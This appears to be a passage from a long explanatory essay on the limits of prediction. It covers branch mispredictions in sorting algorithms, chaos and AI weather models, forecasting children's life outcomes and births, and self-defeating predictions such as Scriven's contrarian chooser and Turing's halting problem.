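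Kaligosi and Sanders, in *How Branch Mispredictions Affect Quicksort* (2006), derived misprediction figures for a random pivot and for one at a fixed percentile, assuming the predictor is set in advance to the side of the pivot that more elements fall on. They also analysed two simple predictors that rely only on earlier results. With a random pivot, a predictor that repeats the last result makes 0.46 × n log2 n errors, and one that changes its prediction only after two errors in a row makes 0.43 × n log2 n. With a pivot at the tenth percentile, their formulas give 0.38 × n log2 n and 0.25 × n log2 n.

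They then timed quicksort on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, whose unusually long pipeline means that each misprediction wastes a lot of time. The lists were random permutations of the numbers from 1 to n, so the program could find a pivot of any rank with almost no computation. All the running times were between 6.8 and 8.4 nanoseconds times n log2 n, or about 0.14 to 0.17 seconds for a million items. The random pivot, the median of three and the exact median took nearly the same time, although the exact median needs the fewest instructions. A pivot at the tenth percentile was faster than any of them. When they varied the percentile, the best pivot had one eleventh of the items below it.

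The advantage depends on the machine. Moving the pivot from the median to the tenth percentile adds 1.13 comparisons for every 0.29 mispredictions it removes, so it saves time only if a misprediction takes longer than about four comparisons. On three other processors, Kaligosi and Sanders found that pivots close to the median were better for long lists. They interpret the Opteron result as a sign that memory speed mattered more there.

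Martínez and colleagues modelled running time as the number of instructions plus a fixed penalty for each misprediction. In their model, the median stops being the best pivot once the penalty exceeds a threshold of 5 to 22 simple instructions, depending on the predictor. A pivot near the tenth percentile becomes the best choice only when the penalty is at least 73. They had expected at most about 62 for the Pentium 4, so either the penalty was larger than they thought or the model leaves something out. When Edelkamp and Weiß repeated the experiment, the best pivot had a sixth of the items below it.

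### Sorting without the branch

Kaligosi and Sanders wrote that for a comparison with even odds, "even the most clever branch prediction algorithm is helpless." To avoid this problem, they suggested separating comparisons from branches. A processor has to guess only when a comparison's result decides which instruction comes next. If it instead stores the result as 0 or 1 and uses that number in arithmetic, the instructions are the same whatever the result.

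BlockQuicksort, by Edelkamp and Weiß, sorts items around a pivot in this way:

1. The program takes a block of 128 items from the left end of the list and compares each with the pivot. It writes the item's position into the next slot of a small buffer every time, whether or not the item has to move.
2. It adds the result of the comparison to a counter that marks the next free slot. The result is 1 if the item belongs on the other side and 0 if it does not. After a 0 the counter stays put, so the next position overwrites this one.
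3. It does the same with a block from the right end.
4. It swaps the items listed in the two buffers, pair by pair, until one buffer is empty. It refills that buffer and continues.

In an example from their slides, the pivot is the letter D and the block holds D, A, K and F in positions 0 to 3. The program writes 0 for the D and advances the counter, because an item equal to the pivot counts as one to swap. It writes 1 for the A but does not advance the counter, so the 2 for the K overwrites the 1. K and F both need to be swapped, so the buffer ends up holding 0, 2 and 3.

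The comparisons are as uncertain as before, and with a good pivot each one still yields nearly a full bit of information. But the processor no longer has to guess the result before calculating it. The remaining branches mostly control loops, which run many times before they exit. Edelkamp and Weiß proved that even a very simple predictor makes at most 6 errors per 128 comparisons, plus a number proportional to the length of the list.

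On about 17 million random integers, the standard C++ sort, which uses quicksort with a median of three, had 10.23 mispredictions per item, or 0.43 × n log2 n in total. BlockQuicksort had 2.25 per item, and about half of those came from the insertion sort it uses to finish short stretches. BlockQuicksort carried out 337 instructions per item, compared with 175 for the standard sort, but it was still faster. On a list of 268 million items, it took about 45 nanoseconds per item, while the standard sort took 85. With most mispredictions gone, the exact median was again the best pivot.

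Elmasry and Katajainen (2012), in *Lean programs, branch mispredictions, and sorting*, proved more generally that any program can be rewritten as a single loop with no other branches, and the branch that repeats the loop is easy to predict. The rewritten program can be too slow to be useful, so they also wrote versions of the standard sorting methods heapsort and mergesort by hand. These make the same number of comparisons as the originals, but the number of mispredictions does not grow with the length of the list.

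Katajainen (2014), in *Sorting programs executing fewer branches*, reports that programs with a few mispredictions per item are often faster than those with almost none. One example is the mergesort that Elmasry, Katajainen and Stenmark (2012) describe in *Branch mispredictions don't affect mergesort*. It makes close to the minimum number of comparisons, its mispredictions grow only in proportion to the length of the list, and it was the fastest method in their tests on integers. A similar change to quicksort made it slower.

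A program can also fix all its comparisons in advance. *Fast sorting, branchless by design* (2026) describes a sorting network, published by Ken Batcher in 1968, that does this. The program compares the same pairs of positions in the same sequence for every list, so no result affects which comparison comes next. As a result, it sometimes makes comparisons whose results it could have inferred. For 1,024 items, Batcher's design uses 28,160 comparisons, about 3.2 times the minimum.

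According to *CAFS* (2026), two other fast sorts, pdqsort and IPS4o, have since adopted branch-free methods derived from BlockQuicksort, and pdqsort is 1.5 to 3 times as fast on random lists as the usual C++ sort. The advantage can disappear when the list is already sorted or nearly sorted, because such a list has far fewer than log2(n!) bits of uncertainty and an ordinary branch predictor predicts most of the comparisons correctly. Edelkamp and Weiß found that the standard sort could be faster than BlockQuicksort on such lists. They cite Intel's advice to replace only unpredictable branches, because a correctly predicted branch is faster than the instructions that would replace it.

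## Weather forecasts and errors that grow

The atmosphere follows fixed physical laws, so its state today largely determines the weather next month. Forecasters know those laws well, but they have to estimate the current state from a limited number of imperfect measurements. Errors in that estimate grow until they make the forecast useless.

### How a small error takes over

A simple rule shows how this happens. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything in front of the decimal point. Repeating it from 0.3141 gives 0.6282, then 0.2564, with no chance involved. If someone measures the starting number as 0.3142, the error doubles at every step. After ten steps, the true value is 0.6384 and the forecast is 0.7408. After thirteen, the forecast is useless, at 0.9264 when the true value is 0.1072.

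Mathematicians call a system chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. The best-known example is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963.

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. The forecast then lasts for

2 × log2(largest possible error / starting error) days

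With errors doubling every two days, a starting error of a thousandth of the maximum reaches the maximum after about ten doublings, or 20 days. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days. A 40-day forecast would need measurements a thousand times more precise than the 20-day one, and a 60-day forecast would need them a million times more precise. A measurement accurate to one part in a thousand provides about ten bits of information about the starting state, and the forecast loses one bit every two days.

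### Lorenz's stronger claim

In 1969 Lorenz argued that there is a fixed limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, which better measurements cannot extend. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, explain that he used a simplified model of turbulence, in which small-scale errors spread to larger scales so quickly that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks. If errors only grew exponentially, better measurements could in principle extend forecasts indefinitely.

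Suppose an error in weather features 1,000 km across takes 5 days to spoil the forecast of the largest patterns. Suppose also that an error in 500 km features takes 2.5 days to spread to the 1,000 km features, an error in 250 km features takes 1.25 days to spread to the 500 km features, and so on, with the time halving at each step. Measuring smaller features then extends the forecast by less each time, and the total always stays below 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10 days.

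| Largest features with errors at the start | Forecast lasts, if each refinement adds 5 days | Forecast lasts, if each refinement adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5 days | 5 days |
| 500 km | 10 days | 7.5 days |
| 250 km | 15 days | 8.75 days |
| 1 km | 55 days | just under 10 days |

The result assumes that the times keep shrinking by a constant factor at ever smaller scales. If they were instead 5 days, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, the total would grow very slowly but without limit, even though each time is shorter than the last.

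The assumption has some physical support. A swirl of air changes in roughly the time the wind takes to cross it, which is its size divided by its wind speed. If halving the size also halved the wind speed, this time would be the same at every scale, and each refinement would add the same amount. But Selz and Craig note that below about 400 km, the energy of atmospheric motion falls less steeply with decreasing size than it does at larger scales. In the standard theory of turbulence, this shallower slope means that halving the size shortens the time by about 37%, enough to make the total finite.

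Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" only for this rapid growth of errors from small scales, though popular accounts often use it for chaos in general. The growth usually starts in storm clouds, where a tiny error can change the whole pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The disturbance then spreads into larger weather systems.

### Where the two weeks come from

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. They also cite a criticism of Lorenz's 1969 model that Lorenz later accepted. The model leaves out friction and the way storms draw energy from temperature differences, so it illustrates how a limit could arise but is a poor guide to how long that limit is.

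Many later estimates come from "twin" experiments. Researchers run a detailed weather model, then run it again from a very slightly different starting state. They treat the first run as the real weather and the second as a forecast of it. Both runs use the same equations, so any error in the forecast must come from the starting state. This separates the effect of missing information from that of a poor method, but the results apply to the real atmosphere only if errors grow there in the same way as in the model.

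According to Vonich and Hakim, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other experiments, errors levelled off at 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Researchers at the University of Miami and a partner institute put the maximum far higher, at around 129 days, according to Physics World.

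Errors in a forecast's starting conditions are still large enough today that they grow mainly at an ordinary exponential rate. Selz and Craig (2023) estimate in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that the butterfly effect would dominate if forecasters reduced these errors to 10–20% of their current size.

### AI models that miss the butterfly effect

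In 2023, Selz and Craig tested whether an AI weather model, Pangu-Weather, reproduces the butterfly effect. Pangu-Weather learned to forecast from 39 years of data instead of from physical equations. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations and a conventional model. Pangu-Weather's forecasts are slightly better than those of the leading conventional model on standard measures.

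They ran Pangu and a conventional model, ICON, from the weather of 26 June 2021. For each model, they made several forecasts from slightly different starting states and measured how far the winds about 9 km above the ground diverged over three days. The starting differences matched the uncertainty in current weather analyses in one experiment and were a thousand times smaller in the other.

With today's uncertainty, the two models broadly agreed. With the tiny differences, ICON's forecasts diverged extremely fast for the first few hours, then slowed to the ordinary rate after about two days. Pangu's diverged almost as slowly as they had with today's uncertainty. After three days, the variance among its forecasts was about 100,000 times smaller than among ICON's. If Pangu were right, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely, which Selz and Craig consider incorrect.

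In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested six AI models and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, errors grew quickly at first, but evenly across the map instead of mostly where it rained. In two models, this fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. They concluded that the growth was numerical noise.

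In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They trained networks of identical design on a simpler system, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on complete data showed something like the effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

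They found a similar trade-off in Pangu, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network's forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network's errors grew more like those in a physical model, and its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this error growth is the real butterfly effect. The 1-hour network also produced implausibly strong variations at the smallest scales. It feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often as the 24-hour network, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up.

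More information can't make an ideal forecaster's predictions worse on average. But a network that simulates the small scales can do worse than one that doesn't, because it produces only one version of them, which soon turns out wrong, and the error spreads. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small scales without their rapid error growth. If so, some of the error in a realistic weather simulation is reducible.

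### Adjusting the starting state with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit in a different way. They looked for starting states that would have produced good long-range forecasts of weather that had already happened. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google, and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran a forecast from ERA5's estimate of the starting state.
2. They compared it with ERA5's record of the weather that followed.
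3. They calculated how a small change in each starting value would affect the total error, and adjusted all the values slightly to reduce it.
4. They repeated this many times, first for two days of weather and then for longer and longer periods.

They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020. Ten days into the forecast, the adjustments reduced the average squared error by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the adjustment to 32 days of weather. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, by the common standard that predicted departures from normal weather correlate with the actual ones at 0.6 or higher. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the typical errors in estimates of it.

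Vonich and Hakim conclude that large-scale weather may be predictable for at least a month in principle. They suggest that small-scale errors, such as those in individual clouds, may grow quickly without much affecting the largest patterns. If so, Lorenz's sum would not limit forecasts of those patterns.

Voosen (2025), in *30-day forecast?*, a news story in *Science*, notes that Vonich and Hakim's method worked only on historical data. Selz likewise told Voosen that nobody had actually forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead. To find the starting state for a 30-day forecast, the method needed a record of the following 30 days. Its forecasts therefore relied on the outcome, so their errors do not show how accurately anyone could forecast without it.

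The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for weeks from some starting state. If the search for such a state had failed in every case, better measurements would have been unlikely to give GraphCast a good 30-day forecast. But a forecaster would have to identify the right state very precisely in advance. Vonich and Hakim found that when they started GraphCast from two nearly identical states, the difference eventually doubled about once a day. Thirty doublings multiply an error by about a billion. To make fine enough adjustments for periods longer than 14 days, they had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, far more than a weather station's thermometer provides.

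A starting state that produces a better forecast may be no closer to the truth. GraphCast's starting state has about 10.8 million adjustable values, and changing them can compensate for mistakes in the model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the states adjusted for GraphCast to another weather model, Pangu, its squared error fell by 21% on day four, when the benefit was greatest, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of this gap may be because Pangu can use only part of the adjusted data.

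In their follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the model's internal weights separately for each forecast. Over ten days, this reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting both reduced it by 80%. It is therefore impossible to tell from a good fit to past weather how much of the original error came from the measurements and how much from the model.

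They then repeated the joint adjustment but accepted only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu's forecast. With this check, GraphCast's improvement on their measure of large-scale error fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu's rose from 14% to 21%. Changes that help both models are more likely to correct real errors in the starting state, but both models learned from ERA5 and may share mistakes. Vonich and Hakim are now less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because the adjustments may partly have fitted quirks of particular weather records.

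### A ceiling for any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. They wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They imagine a mind that has unlimited memory and computing power and makes no mistakes of method, but still has to obey the laws of physics. Its measurements would have finite precision, and quantum mechanics makes some uncertainty at the atomic scale unavoidable. Even without the butterfly effect, an error of one part in 10^20 that doubled every two days would grow as large as the quantity being forecast in 133 days.

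Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days. Current forecasts come close to that limit, but the twin experiments suggest that a better forecaster could predict the weather at least several days further ahead. Heninger and Johnson also acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system may remain predictable when individual events are not. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but she can use past years to give good odds. But in some systems, the statistics also change chaotically.

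*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) uses pinball as an example. Nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns, because each bounce magnifies small errors. A more intelligent player could still do better by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. AI Impacts also describes the weather as partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, as long as someone adjusts the intervention every day to deal with new errors.

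This kind of control needs only short forecasts. If departures from a desired course double every two days and a controller measures and corrects them once a day, they grow by 41% between corrections. If each correction then halves the departure, it shrinks by about 29% a day overall, until it is about as small as the errors in measuring and correcting it. The controller only has to predict a day ahead, but it must be able to push the system hard enough. Pinball flippers can send the ball back up the board, but cloud seeding can do little to redirect a large storm.

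## Forecasting how children's lives turn out

Weather researchers can estimate how fast forecast errors grow by running a model of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting conditions. Nobody has a comparable model of a childhood, so when forecasts of children's lives are inaccurate, researchers have to judge from the failures themselves how much of the error comes from the method, the data or chance. They disagree about whether anyone can settle the question.

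### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study, now called the Future of Families study, has followed several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In 2017, before outside researchers had the age-15 data, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues held a contest to predict six of the outcomes at that age. They described it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The outcomes were the child's grades and grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training.

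Contestants had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, including interviews with parents and teachers, test scores and interviewers' observations of the home. They also received the outcomes for half of the families to train their models. The organisers withheld the other outcomes for scoring. Because 160 teams submitted valid forecasts for the same task, a poor result could not easily be one team's fault.

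The contest's score was R², which compares a forecaster's squared errors with those from giving every family the average outcome:

R² = 1 − (forecaster's average squared error / average squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect forecaster has an R² of 1, and one who does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means a fifth less squared error than predicting the average, which makes the typical error only about 11% smaller.

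Salganik and colleagues also tested a simple model with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, at age 9. This model's predictions were only slightly worse than those of the winning entries and better than those of many others.

### What the teams' agreement shows

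The teams used different methods but made similar forecasts. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth.

Almost any set of sensible forecasters with little to go on would make forecasts that are closer to each other than to the truth, because they would all stay near the average. This pattern is therefore not strong evidence of a limit. Suppose two calibrated forecasters each reach an R² of 0.2 using unrelated information. The average squared gap between their forecasts is 40% of the average squared error from always guessing the average, while the average squared gap between each forecast and the truth is 80% of it.

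A better test is to combine the forecasts. Averaging those two would raise R² from 0.2 to 0.3. When Salganik and colleagues combined the teams' submissions, accuracy barely improved, so the teams had probably found much the same information. A poor choice of algorithm is therefore unlikely to have been the main problem.

But the teams all learned from the same 2,121 families, and could all have missed a pattern that only shows up in a larger sample. None had genetic or geographic data, which the organisers left out to protect the families' privacy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what test scores can establish, concludes that the contest does not show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable. It accepts the narrower claim that forecasts from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people.

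### What the survey missed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out where the errors came from. They focused on grades, for which the best R² was 0.19. They mostly chose children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's forecast, and included some whose grades it had predicted well for comparison. The person leading each interview did not know the child's grades or the forecast, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

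The model could use surveys only up to age 9, and some of the children went through something important after that. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could supervise him. During the term whose grades the model was predicting, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he got 1.75.

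In other cases the survey could have collected the information but didn't. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Her grandparents gave her an address that let her enrol in a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, compared with a forecast of 3.04.

The survey asked Hennessey how close she felt to her mother, and she chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". In the interview, she described physical fights and said that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model could not distinguish her from children who were merely distant from their mothers. It predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

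These explanations came after the fact, and researchers who look for a reason behind a surprising grade will often find one. Other children may have lost a parent without their grades falling. Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the errors. Measuring their effect would require recording them for every family and checking whether the forecasts improve. The interviews also did not suggest a short list of extra questions that would have helped greatly. For example, one boy had a wealthy mentor from another state, and another had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement.

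### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg and colleagues split the expected squared error into two parts, much as the log loss splits into conditional entropy and divergence:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error and learning error are defined using groups of children whose recorded variables are all identical. A model has to make the same forecast for everyone in a group, and the best forecast is the group's true average outcome. The irreducible error is how much the children's outcomes vary around that average. The learning error is the squared difference between the model's forecast and the average.

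Suppose half the children in a group have grade averages of 2.0 and the other half have 3.0. The best forecast is 2.5, which leaves an irreducible error of 0.5² = 0.25. A model that predicts 2.7 adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.29.

Learning the true averages is very hard when there are many variables. If all 12,942 were yes/no questions, they would allow 2^12,942 combinations of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who narrows the list to 1,000 variables and uses a model with only simple effects and interactions between pairs. That model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

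Adding more families to the data reduces the learning error but doesn't change the irreducible error. Adding more variables about each family can reduce the irreducible error, but it may increase the learning error because the same number of families has to cover more combinations of their values.

Some learning error would also remain with any method, because 2,121 families may be too few to show the true averages. A larger study could remove that part of the error.

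### Yan and Rahal's objection

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2025), a short article in *Nature Computational Science*, Yan and Rahal object to calling life outcomes unpredictable. They argue that failing to predict an outcome with one set of information doesn't prove that forecasters would fail with another. They write that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future", and worry that calling them unpredictable could discourage policies that use forecasts to prevent harm.

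Their own decomposition starts with a model's current prediction and adds four corrections to reach the true outcome:

true outcome = current prediction + gain from better facts about the person + gain from measuring the outcome better + gain from a better model + chance

Suppose a model predicts a grade average of 3.0 for a student whose true average is 2.2. With complete and accurate facts about the student, the model would predict 2.6. If it had also learned from school records instead of self-reported grades, it would predict 2.5. The best possible model would predict 2.4, and the remaining error of 0.2 is due to chance.

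The equation always holds, because each step starts where the one before it ended. But a researcher in this example would see only the 3.0 and the 2.2, a total error of 0.8, and nothing in the data would show that a quarter of it is chance. Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know whether all the removable error has been removed. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, where they work, says in its summary of their view that we can never know whether improvement is possible in open and changing systems unless the predictions are already perfect.

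Yan and Rahal disagree with Lundberg and colleagues less than it seems. Both groups say that a different task, with different variables, would have a different irreducible error. But Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be the norm when researchers use long-running surveys to predict life outcomes, though they describe this as speculation that needs testing. Yan and Rahal think that even such statements should be tentative.

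### Which limits anyone can prove

The best entry in a prediction contest sets only a lower limit on how predictable an outcome is, because someone may invent a better method. Showing that the outcome can't be predicted any better takes an argument that covers every possible method.

There is such a proof for sorting. Yan and Rahal's objection does not apply to it, because the proof assumes nothing about how good existing methods are. But the proof starts from known probabilities, with every order of the list equally likely, and nobody knows the true probabilities for a child's grades.

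Researchers can sometimes estimate a limit to prediction without a proof. Suppose a forecaster may use only four yes/no facts about each family. These divide the 4,242 families into 16 groups, averaging about 265 families each. Groups of that size let researchers estimate each group's average grade fairly well. The variation within the groups then gives a good estimate of the error that would remain for any method using only those four facts. With 12,942 variables, hardly any two families would match, so researchers could not measure variation within groups.

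Yan and Rahal are therefore right about predictability in their broad sense, which allows for any information people might one day collect. When the information set is fixed and small, researchers can come close to knowing how much error is irreducible. The contest falls between these cases because its information set was fixed but too large for anyone to measure that error directly.

The contest's results are informative even though the final limit on prediction is uncertain. An agency that wants to use a model to decide which families to help has to work with the data and methods it has. Salganik and colleagues recommend that it first check whether a model can be accurate enough for that purpose and whether a complex model beats a simple one.

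### More outcomes from the same families

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the contest's six outcomes happened to be hard to predict. It used data from the same study as the contest to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the procedure did no better than guessing the average.

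A few outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Even for these outcomes, complex models usually added little. For height, a model using only the child's sex reached 0.33. Adding the child's height for age at 9 raised this to 0.62, the same as the full procedure.

The results also somewhat support Yan and Rahal's point about measuring the outcome. Scales that combine several survey answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because combining answers partly cancels out their random errors. But 0.06 is still low, and both figures come from standard methods applied to half of the study's families. Cantrell and colleagues have kept the other half for a final check, and they leave open whether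 newer methods would do better.

### Richer records

Yan and Rahal expect more from government records and new kinds of AI model. One of their examples is life2vec, from Savcisens and colleagues' *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023). The model treats a person's health and work history in Danish records as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. One test was to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the next four years. The model did better for groups with more health events on record, but the total number of events made no significant difference. This suggests that relevant records matter more than long ones, although a test on adult deaths is weak evidence of how predictable children's grades are.

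*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of PreFer, a Dutch contest that compared predictions from a survey with predictions from richer government records. The 147 participants tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to the end of 2020. Some used a survey of 1,382 people whose outcomes were available. Others used government registers covering about 6 million people, with data on family, income, work, housing and neighbourhood.

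The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two percentages. The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. For the best survey model, these percentages were 66% and 91%.

| Forecast | F1 with registers | F1 with survey |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intention to have children, alone | not available | 0.64 |
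| Version of life2vec | 0.57 | not tested |
| Language model trained on life histories | 0.57 | not tested |
| Best entry | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The first row somewhat understates how well the simple models performed, because they predicted a birth only when its probability was above 50%, whereas several teams adjusted this threshold to raise their scores.

The survey model's lead over the register model is also smaller than it appears, because F1 tends to be higher for more common outcomes, and 22% of the people in the survey had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the survey model scored 0.63. The register model still did no better, although it was trained on about 4 million people and the survey model on fewer than a thousand.

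Training the register model on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved it, and the survey model's gains shrank beyond about 1,000. Adding a different kind of information helped more. For people with data in both sources, adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68. When Sivak and colleagues removed the questions about intentions, the survey models became much worse, and nothing else in the survey made up for the loss. This fits Young's distinction between uncertainty that more of the same data can remove and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove.

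### A ceiling from biology

Births have an advantage over grades for estimating a limit, because medical research has measured some of the chance involved. Sivak and colleagues used it to simulate a population in which they controlled what a forecaster could know:

1. They copied the age, partnership status and intentions of real women from the survey.
2. Simulated people with a partner and a wish for a child within three years tried to conceive every month. Whether they succeeded, and whether the pregnancy led to a birth, depended on their age and on chance.
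3. Nobody else had a child, except for a small number whose contraception failed at random.
4. A model that knew only age, partnership status and intentions then predicted the births.

Apart from chance, only these characteristics affected outcomes in the simulation, so the model's errors show how much chance limits prediction. If contraceptive failure accounts for 1% of births, the highest possible F1 is about 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it accounts for all unplanned births, which make up 17% of Dutch births, these limits fall to 0.86 and 0.88.

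The best register model scored 0.59, far below either figure. The gap is less certain for the survey, which had only 395 people in its test group. The 95% ranges overlap slightly, at 0.68 to 0.83 for the best entry and 0.81 to 0.92 for the lower ceiling.

Like the weather researchers' twin experiments, the simulation applies to the real world only as far as its assumptions hold. Sivak and colleagues point out that the true ceiling could be higher, since some of what they treat as chance may depend on genes or the environment. It could be lower, because the simulated people never separate, change their minds or put off trying. They think they have probably underestimated the role of chance overall.

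Some of the missing information already existed when the forecasts began. Most babies born in the first nine months of 2021, a quarter of the forecast period, had been conceived by the end of 2020. Records of prenatal care would have revealed many of these pregnancies, but the organisers left medical treatment out of the register data because it was too sensitive. Predicting the later births would take information that is much harder to get. Sivak, Rahal and colleagues give the examples of biological conditions in each monthly cycle and events inside individual cells. They conclude that much of this uncertainty probably can't be reduced in practice, even if it is not truly random.

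## Systems that react to the forecast or allow no shortcut

A forecaster can have every relevant fact and still fail when the outcome depends on the forecast itself, or when working out the answer takes as long as waiting for it. These cases differ from those where information is missing, as when a weather forecaster lacks exact measurements or a forecaster of births may not know who is already pregnant.

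### A machine that does the opposite

Suppose a machine controls a lamp. At noon a forecaster types in whether the lamp will be on or off a minute later, and the machine then does the opposite. Her typed forecast will be wrong even if she knows the machine's complete design and has unlimited computing power. Nothing about the lamp is random. Once she types "on", she and anyone watching know that the lamp will be off. She could write "off" on a piece of paper and keep it in her pocket, and that forecast would be right.

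The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that keeping a forecast secret is not always enough. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes a person who meets three conditions:

1. He chooses rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.
2. Surprising the predictor is worth more to him than the difference between the best option and the worst.
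3. He knows all the information the predictor has about him, and has time to work out what it implies before he chooses.

Suppose the information implies that he will take option A. He works this out too and takes something else, so the information must have contained a mistake. Accurate information therefore can't imply any prediction of his choice, so the predictor has no prediction to keep secret. Scriven adds that contrariness is easy to program, so the argument also covers computers. He concludes that even in a world where everything has a cause, some behaviour would be impossible to predict, although it might be possible to explain it exactly afterwards.

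Scriven accepts that a predictor can succeed by using information the chooser doesn't suspect the predictor has. But acting on a correct prediction may reveal that the predictor knows more than the chooser thought, so Scriven advises saving such information until there is a lot to gain from using it.

In a 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson argue that Scriven's proof assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the chooser both have enough computing time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, which depends on the chooser's calculations. The chooser has to work out what the predictor will conclude, which depends on the predictor's calculations. Suppose that each can finish only by doing more steps than the other. A predictor with 2,000 steps can then finish against a chooser with 1,000, but not against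 one with 3,000. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both can finish.

Michael Scriven tried to prove that there could be a chooser whom no predictor could predict. In "Scriven on Human Unpredictability", David Lewis and Jane Richardson accept only the weaker conclusion that for every predictor there is some chooser it can't predict. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't fix Scriven's proof, because the predictor could also have unlimited time, and then neither would ever finish.

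This reply applies when the chooser has to reconstruct a secret forecast. The lamp machine receives the forecast directly and needs almost no computation to do the opposite, so a faster computer would not help the forecaster.

### Turing's halting problem

A similar construction, which goes back to Alan Turing in 1936, shows that no program can tell for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody claims to have written one, called H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always finishes and reports either "stops" or "runs forever". Anyone could then use H to build another program, D:

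1. D takes the text of a program as its input.
2. It runs H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H reports "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs forever", D stops.

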